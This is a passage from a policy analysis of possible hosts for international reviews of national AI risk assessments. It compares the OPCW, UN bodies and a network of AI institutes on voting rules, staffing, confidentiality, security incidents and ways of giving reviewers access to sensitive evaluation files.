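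The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes, according to Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018). The Stockholm research institute SIPRI records 82 votes in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions. Abstentions do not count towards the total, so 77% of the votes counted were in favour. The proposal would have failed if 12 supporters had voted against it. The United States supported it, but might well oppose a proposal to judge American AI assessments, and could probably persuade several allies to do the same.

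The new investigators concluded in 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require. The Executive Council then adopted a decision on Syria by vote, HSToday reported, and in 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. The OPCW could not previously have investigated who was responsible for the attack, and the finding came three years after it.

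The dispute soon spread. In late 2018 a conference to review the whole convention ended without an agreed document because members disagreed about Syria and about attribution (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*). In 2021 members had to vote on the budget for the next two years, which they approved by 102 to 12 with 18 abstentions (The Trench, *OPCW*). Some had wanted separate votes on the programme and the money. At the 30th Conference of States Parties in November 2025, a Chinese diplomat complained that members were abandoning the tradition of consensus and increasingly calling for votes (China Daily, 2025). Russia lost an election for a seat on the Executive Council at the same conference (German Federal Foreign Office, *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*).

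The 2018 decision did not cause all of this. Russia's war against Ukraine would have divided the members anyway, and the Director-General blamed a decade of inflation for the pressure on the budget. The OPCW's ordinary work continued, including plant inspections and the working group on AI, which the United States and China both supported. The organisation's verdicts led to years of quarrels, but it could keep working through them because no single member could block its budget.

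### The panel that one veto ended

For almost 15 years, a group of UN experts monitored sanctions against North Korea and reported to the Security Council twice a year on who was breaking them. The Council had to renew the group's mandate every year, and any of the five permanent members could veto the renewal.

The negotiations in early 2024 were unusually difficult. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), China wanted fewer reports, and wanted the Council's sanctions committee to endorse each one before the Council received it. China and Russia sit on that committee, so the change could have let them block unwelcome findings. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them each year. The experts were also divided over whether they had the authority to report on individual missile launches.

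On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, according to the Associated Press (2024). The sanctions remained in force, but the panel closed at the end of April.

Russia's ambassador said that the panel added nothing and had been reduced to "playing along with Western approaches" (Xinhua's *Russia vetoes UNSC draft resolution on DPRK* (2024)). In a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, a group of governments said that Russia wanted to silence reporting on its own violations. Both accounts have some support. Most of the panel's defenders were Western governments and their allies, and several had accused Russia of buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. But Russia chose to end the panel, when even a biased panel could have been reformed by replacing its members.

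In October 2024 the United States and ten partners, including Japan and South Korea, created a replacement outside the UN. Its steering committee first met in February 2025, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team published its first report that May, 13 months after the panel closed, and a second in October. North Korea dismissed the team as "recklessly formed", according to The Standard's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity KCNA says*. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says some Council members appear to think the team carries less authority than a body with a Council mandate. A group of like-minded states can therefore keep investigating after a veto, but it will have more trouble convincing other states.

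A host for AI reviews should avoid mandates that expire unless everyone agrees to renew them, because a single angry government might be able to close the body by refusing. That government would have to assemble a majority to close a body with an open-ended mandate. The draft plan for a scientific mechanism under the Biological Weapons Convention includes an expiring mandate of this kind.

### The votes each host would need

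The next table shows which decision would let each host publish findings on a named state's assessment. Requiring states to hand over the files would take a further agreement, and so would creating any obligation on which a compliance finding could be based.

| Host | Decision needed | Who votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | New terms of reference from the General Assembly | 193 UN member states | More than half of those voting, or two-thirds if the Assembly treats the question as important |
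| The Network | An agreement to issue findings | Ten members | No known rule, so probably all ten |
| OPCW | A decision by the conference of member states, for chemical risks only | 193 member states | Two-thirds of those voting, if consensus fails |
| BWC body | A decision by a review conference, for biological risks only | More than 180 member states | Consensus |
| New institution | A founding agreement or treaty, or a General Assembly resolution for a UN office | The founding states, or all UN members | All founders, or the Assembly's usual majority |
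| No international host | Consent to each review | The government under review and its chosen partners | Either side can refuse |

The General Assembly's rule is the easiest to meet, but a majority there could pass a resolution that the United States and China both opposed. The UN Panel would then be allowed to judge their assessments but would have no way to see them. The OPCW's rule is a better compromise, because a proposal needs broad support but not the agreement of every member. The BWC's rule would give a verdict the most legitimacy, but its members are unlikely to agree to allow one.

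### About ten full-time reviewers

The number of staff needed is easier to estimate. If, for example, 12 states each submitted two files a year, and six reviewers spent three weeks each on every file, the 24 files would take 432 reviewer-weeks. If a full-time reviewer works 44 weeks a year, that comes to about ten posts.

Ten posts are not expensive for an established organisation. Assuming each cost €200,000 a year with overheads, the total would be €2 million a year, a little over 2% of the OPCW's annual budget and perhaps a fifth of the American evaluation centre's.

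Smaller bodies would struggle to do the reviews. The UN Panel's 40 members would each have to work unpaid for almost 11 weeks a year, about a quarter of their working time. The BWC's proposed committee of up to 25 experts would meet for six days a year, a combined total of at most 30 working weeks, or 7% of the time the reviews would take.

The estimate is also optimistic for adequacy findings, because it allows only 18 reviewer-weeks per file. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. At that rate, 77 people would have sent roughly 65,000 prompts over about 37 sessions. One reviewer spending a minute on each would need 27 weeks of 40 hours, so reviewers would have to read a sample or use software to find the important ones.

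If governments formally objected to half the files, and each objection took all six reviewers another week, the total would rise to 504 reviewer-weeks, or between 11 and 12 posts.

Even a small sum can be hard to obtain if members dislike its purpose. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the United States backed an OPCW budget with no increase in cash terms, which means a cut after inflation. Under such a budget, hiring ten reviewers would mean cutting other staff unless a few governments volunteered to pay for them. The obvious place to save would be inspections of chemical plants. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, Britain had just welcomed an increase in the number of these inspections, and it would be reluctant to see that number fall again. Voluntary funding would avoid that choice, but a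 government that paid for the reviewers could threaten to stop.

### Letting one body write the method and another apply it

A host could try to protect its scientists by keeping them away from individual cases. One group would write the rules for a sound assessment, and a second would check Country A's assessment against them. If Country A objected to the verdict, it would have to challenge the second group, and the first could continue its research.

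Climate policy already works somewhat like this. The IPCC publishes guidelines on how countries should calculate their greenhouse gas emissions, but it does not rule on whether a particular country has followed them. Expert teams working under the UN climate treaties review the countries' figures, and the Paris Agreement requires those reviews to be non-punitive and to respect national sovereignty.

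The comparison supports the idea but makes it look easier than it would be. A tonne of carbon dioxide means the same thing in every country, and the guidelines only have to say how to count it. The scientists who write a method for uplift trials would also have to say how much uplift is too much, or leave the reviewers to decide. A result like that of Hong and colleagues would fail if they chose an upper limit of 2 and pass if they chose 3. Governments that knew their own results would lobby for the limit that suited them, much as they fought over income groups in 2014. Separating the method from the verdict would then move the political fight to the method and involve the scientists who write it.

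The scientists could reduce this problem by fixing their thresholds before any state submitted a file, just as Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before their trial began. Governments would still lobby, but with less idea of who would benefit. They might know their own past results, but not the results for future models.

The scientists could also refuse to define "little" and require assessors to state a number. Country A would have to write, for example, that M no more than doubles a novice's odds of success. Reviewers could then check that claim against the data and leave governments to decide whether a doubling is tolerable. Because the interval from its small trial was so wide, Country A could honestly claim only that M raised the odds less than sixfold. Few ministers would find that reassuring, so Country A would have a good reason to run a larger trial.

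No method can completely remove the reviewers' discretion. They would still have to decide whether Country A's task was a fair test of a novice and whether its staff had tried hard enough to get M's best performance. In difficult cases they would put questions to the scientists, who could answer in general terms without being told which country was involved. The scientists would often guess the country, though, because few countries run such trials.

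The separation would also need to cover funding and voting. The OPCW's investigators and its plant inspectors do different jobs but share a budget, so a government that objects to the investigators can hinder both. If the UN Panel wrote the common method and evaluators under the OPCW applied its chemical part, a government angry about a verdict would have to campaign in two organisations with different rules. However, two organisations would take longer to correct a bad method, and AI models could change considerably in the meantime.

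The shortage of specialists makes a strict separation difficult. The people best able to write a method for uplift trials are often the best able to review one, so a rule that nobody may do both would weaken both groups. A workable compromise would let specialists move between the groups but bar them from reviewing any file under a threshold they had helped to set. Country A could still complain that the reviewers were friends of the people who had set it, and because the field is so small, the complaint would often be true.

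## Who can be trusted with the evidence

Even reviewers with no ties to the people who set the thresholds would have to read Country A's file, and a leak of anything in it beyond the public summary could hurt somebody. The task list and transcripts contain weapons knowledge, and the developer's logs may contain trade secrets. An intelligence report could expose an informant, and someone could use a record of successful jailbreaks to repeat them.

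These dangers last for different lengths of time. A software flaw stops mattering once everyone has installed the fix. A jailbreak stops working once M's developer blocks it, but if people have downloaded M, it will still work on their copies, which nobody can recall. Whatever the transcripts reveal about growing a pathogen will still be true in 30 years. A host would therefore have to keep some pages secret for months and others for longer than any of its reviewers will work there.

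The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six reviewers, 33% with the UN Panel's 40 members, and 86% with one official from each of the OPCW's 193 member states. The 1% is invented and some readers are more careful than others, but a host that had to show the file to all its members could hardly keep it secret.

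### How the OPCW would handle the file

The OPCW has the most detailed confidentiality rules of any existing candidate. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* contains the main obligations. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality, which dates from 1997, sets out the procedures (OPCW 2017).

If Country A sent the chemical part of its file to The Hague, it would choose the classification itself, and nobody could lower that classification without its written consent. The policy has three levels:

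| Level | Harm a leak could do | What Country A might put there |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to the convention, a state or a company | An outline of the trial |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | The full protocol and statistics |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | The task list, transcripts and any intelligence |

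The last column is a judgement, because negotiators wrote the policy with chemical plants in mind.

A document's classification level determines how staff must protect it, but they may read it only if they need it for a particular task, whatever their seniority. Staff also need written permission in each case for Highly Protected papers. The Secretariat must notify Country A at least 30 days before clearing someone to read confidential information about Country A, and it records each time a staff member gains access.

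Every employee signs a secrecy agreement, which under the annex covers their employment and the five years after it. A separate rule forbids former staff to disclose confidential information and has no time limit, which matters for the transcripts about pathogens or nerve agents.

Outside specialists, such as OPCW-designated evaluators, could read the file if the Director-General authorised them and they too signed secrecy agreements. But the policy allows this only for functions "integral to the Convention's implementation". A voluntary review of a chatbot trial might not qualify, so member states should confirm that it does before anyone sends a file.

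Other rules that suit chemical plants would cause problems here. Staff may not seek, record or keep confidential information that is irrelevant to the convention, so Country A would first have to remove its tests on viruses and power stations. The Secretariat also routinely shares each member's annual declarations with all the others, whatever their classification. If states added questions about AI to these declarations, 192 other governments could read Country A's answers, so only the public summary belongs there.

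If part of the file leaked, the Director-General would have to investigate as soon as there was sufficient indication of a breach, or if a state alleged one. He or she could suspend a suspect in the meantime. The investigators' full report would go to those directly involved, and any member state could request a version without the secrets. Current staff face disciplinary measures. The Director-General can censure former staff in writing, bar them from future jobs at the OPCW or take away financial entitlements. In a serious case, he or she can waive a person's immunity so that a national court can try them. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability, so M's developer could not recover its losses from the organisation.

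A state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report can ask for a hearing before the Confidentiality Commission. The conference of member states appoints the commission's 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions, for two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity and may have backgrounds in law, the chemical industry or data security. The commission handles disputes between states, or between a state and the OPCW. A company cannot ask for a hearing, so M's developer would have to persuade a government to bring its complaint.

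### An attack from outside and a leak from inside

In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence agents tried to hack the OPCW's wi-fi network, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). They had travelled on diplomatic passports. Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch intelligence watched them as they hired a car, scouted the area and set up in the hotel next door. The Dutch service stopped the operation on 13 April with British help, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Netherlands expelled the men immediately and told the public in October.

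The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in England, though Dutch officials said they did not know whether the investigation was the motive. Member states had not yet voted to let the OPCW name attackers. A host that issued no verdicts could therefore still become a target, especially if it held information about how to misuse advanced AI models.

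Eight days after the public disclosure, the Director-General asked for a special fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and the physical security of the OPCW's premises (OPCW, *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund for Cybersecurity, Business Continuity*, 2018). Part of the money would come from a budget surplus. Member states approved the fund that November. The timing suggests the attack influenced the decision, although the OPCW would have needed to update its systems anyway.

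The OPCW's *Financial Status of the Special Fund for Cyber Security, Business Continuity* (2020) reports that by September 2020 the OPCW had committed or was about to commit the fund's remaining €440,027, and that the Director-General asked for another year. Britain gave about £700,000 to a related trust fund that November, according to Diplomat Magazine's *United Kingdom Contributes to OPCW* (2020), and the OPCW (2021) reported European Union support the next year. A host for AI files should pay for its security from its regular budget, since donors can stop giving.

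The OPCW's best-known leak involved insiders, so better defences against hackers would not have prevented it. In May 2019 a website published an internal engineering assessment about an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and critics used it to question the OPCW's findings. In its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the OPCW blamed two former inspectors for mishandling confidential information. One told a senior official that he would share only public material, then gave university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it. The other continued to discuss Highly Protected information with staff after he left.

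The outside investigators interviewed 29 people over about seven months, but both men refused to cooperate. The investigators could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website. The OPCW then announced compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, who would also have to confirm every year that they understood their obligations. It began comparing its rules with those of six other international organisations.

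A United Nations (2020) document summarises another side of the dispute. A speaker said that the team had serious misgivings in July 2018 about whether a chemical attack had occurred. He denied being a whistle-blower and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter. The OPCW replied in its investigation report that the two inspectors had not seen most of the later evidence.

Whoever was right about Douma, reviewers of AI assessments will also disagree about evidence, because the same trial can support opposite conclusions. A reviewer who feels ignored may leak the file, believing the public should see it. The host could reduce this risk by letting dissenters write a minority opinion and promising to publish it with the secrets removed.

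### What the other hosts have

The IAEA's rules resemble the OPCW's. Under its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, it must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and a state may refuse a proposed inspector. A state can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, so that it doesn't have to send the documents to Vienna. The agency's computers have not all been secure enough to hold its most sensitive files. In 2012, hackers stole experts' contact details from an old server and published them.

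Under a bulletin the Secretary-General issued in 2007, UN Secretariat staff mark sensitive documents "confidential" or "strictly confidential", depending on how much damage a leak could do. Confidential documents normally become public after 20 years, but officials can keep strictly confidential ones closed for longer. Twenty years is long enough to keep a software flaw secret but may be too short for a transcript about a pathogen.

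The UN Panel's secretariat works under these rules, but the panel's 40 members are outside experts. They have promised not to take instructions from governments, but that promise does not oblige them to keep a government's secrets. The panel would need a secrecy agreement for its members, a secure place to read and a procedure for handling leaks before it could accept Country A's task list.

The BWC's support unit belongs to the UN's disarmament office, so the same bulletin applies to it. The unit also runs a website where states can choose to let only other members read their confidence-building reports, but more than 180 governments could still read them. States could base stricter rules on the confidentiality provisions that negotiators drafted for the failed verification protocol. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) evaluated those provisions the year before the talks collapsed.

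Hosts inside the UN would also depend on its computer networks. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not publicly acknowledge the breach until The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, reported it in January 2020.

The Network has no known confidentiality rules of its own, so each institute follows its government's. A government clears staff after checking their backgrounds, and another government accepts that clearance only if the two have agreed to recognise it. Agreements on sharing secrets usually forbid the recipient to pass them on without the original owner's permission. Under such an agreement, for example, British staff could not show a file from Japan to their Kenyan colleagues unless Japan agreed.

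Four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and have long shared secrets with one another. They could probably review one another's files much sooner than the whole Network could. But American law puts nuclear weapons designs in a separate category, which the United States shares with Britain under a 1958 agreement, so the Australian and Canadian reviewers might have to sit out the nuclear part of a review.

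The table assumes that Country A is willing to share its file.

| Host | What its reviewers could read now | What would need new rules |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | The public summary | The methods and tasks, the raw data, and access to M and the intelligence |
| The Network | The public summary; one institute could read more if its government has a suitable agreement with Country A | Sharing the rest among all ten members |
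| OPCW | The public summary; its staff could probably also receive the methods, tasks and raw data on chemicals | Access for outside evaluators, use of M, and any intelligence that Country A's own laws keep from foreigners |
| BWC body | The public summary | The other three parts |
| New institution | Nothing until it exists | All the secret parts, though the founders could copy the OPCW's rules |
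| No international host | Whatever Country A's agreements with its chosen partners cover, possibly all four parts | Access for a rival government |

The OPCW could therefore receive more of the file than its current staff could assess. Its rules for handling documents also don't provide a safe way to use M. The OPCW's working group on AI considers secure computing and rules on data prerequisites for the organisation's own use of AI, and running a dangerous model for a review would require at least as much. M's developer would probably refuse to give any host a copy, because anyone who stole it could run M without paying and without its safeguards. Reviewers would more likely use M through the developer's servers, where the developer could see their questions and the US government could interrupt their access.

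### Reviewers of the wrong nationality

The US order of June 2026 suspending foreign access to two Anthropic models shows how a review could stop overnight. The Commerce Department sent the order, an export control, as a letter, a US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

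Suppose a team with members from Britain, Canada, China, Japan, Kenya and the United States had been testing Mythos 5 for a host that month. The order would have excluded everyone but the American, who would also have lost access because Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Moving the team to a secure room in Washington would not have helped, since the order also applied inside the United States. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic's chief executive has proposed giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, but this order covered foreign employees too.

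*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationalities. Better controls would help ordinary American customers but could make a future order worse for reviewers, because a company could exclude the team's five foreigners and let the American continue. If the team were reviewing an American assessment, its only remaining tester would come from the country under review.

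To protect itself, a host could ask the US government for a written licence naming each reviewer, since checking six passports is much easier than checking millions of users. The government could still withdraw the licence, but it would have to explain why to an international organisation and its members. The host could also run the most important tests first and save the results. According to press reports, the order covered access to the models but not records of earlier tests, so foreign reviewers could probably have continued reading transcripts. If a model is available for anyone to download, reviewers could use their own copy.

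### Ways to show reviewers the file

A host and Country A could limit the danger by changing where reviewers read the file, who reads it, how much of it they see or what they publish. Each of the four designs below makes one of these changes, in that order, and a review could combine them.

| Design | Most demanding review it could support | What outsiders must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room in the reviewed state | Adequacy finding, if reviewers can analyse the raw data there | Country A showed them the real and complete file |
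| Small cleared team | Adequacy finding, with access to M if the developer and governments agree | Country A did not keep out the toughest reviewers |
| Redacted file | Method review, with little to say about the choice of tasks | Country A removed dangerous details and not its mistakes |
| Public finding with a confidential annex | Whatever the reviewers' access to the file supports | The secret reasons justify the public verdict |

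Country A would keep the file in a guarded reading room on its own territory. Reviewers would leave their phones outside, work on a computer with no network connection and take away only notes that Country A had checked for secrets. OPCW inspectors already work in a similar way when they read plans and other sensitive papers that stay locked up at a chemical plant.

The arrangement gives Country A a great deal of control. It could remove the worst transcripts before the reviewers arrived, or delete criticisms from the reviewers' notes when it checked them. Reviewers could therefore insist on choosing transcripts at random. If M had given seriously dangerous help in 5% of a large set of transcripts, a sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. Reviewers would also need to compare the number of transcripts with the number in the developer's logs, because a random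 sample would not show whether Country A had removed any.

The host could instead choose a small team of specialists and ask Country A to clear them. They could read all the evidence and discuss it freely with one another, which would help with hard questions about whether a novice's success mattered. But Country A might refuse to clear anyone with a reputation for being strict. To limit this, the host could propose nine people for six places, let Country A reject up to three without giving reasons, and publish the number it rejected.

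Small teams also limit who can take part. Country A might clear reviewers from allies within weeks and never clear one from a rival. Governments outside its alliances would then have to rely on a finding by reviewers they did not help choose.

Country A could redact its files by replacing each weapons task with a number and a general description. Reviewers from almost any country could then read them without a clearance.

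They could check the statistics and see from the share of novices who succeeded without M that the task was neither trivial nor impossible, but they could not tell whether it was closely related to making a weapon.

**Public findings with confidential annexes.** After any of these reviews, the host could publish the verdict, the reviewers' names and a list of what they had read, and put the detailed reasons in an annex for a few cleared officials. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University has similarly argued that evaluators should keep confidential any findings that could help an attacker, according to Biometric Update.

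The host and Country A should agree on the form of the verdict before the review begins. Under the OPCW's present policy, the Director-General normally needs a state's written consent to release confidential information about it. Country A could therefore volunteer its file, dislike the result and block its publication. To prevent this, Country A could agree in advance to the publication of one of three short answers: the evidence supports its conclusion, the evidence does not support it, or the reviewers could not tell. The third answer should include a list of what Country A withheld, so that the country could not gain by hiding a weak trial.

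The host could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from the complete text. Changing even one character would change the code. If officials or a court opened the annex years later, they could use the code to confirm that they had the same file the reviewers had read. They would need other means to find out whether Country A had left anything out before the host took the fingerprint.
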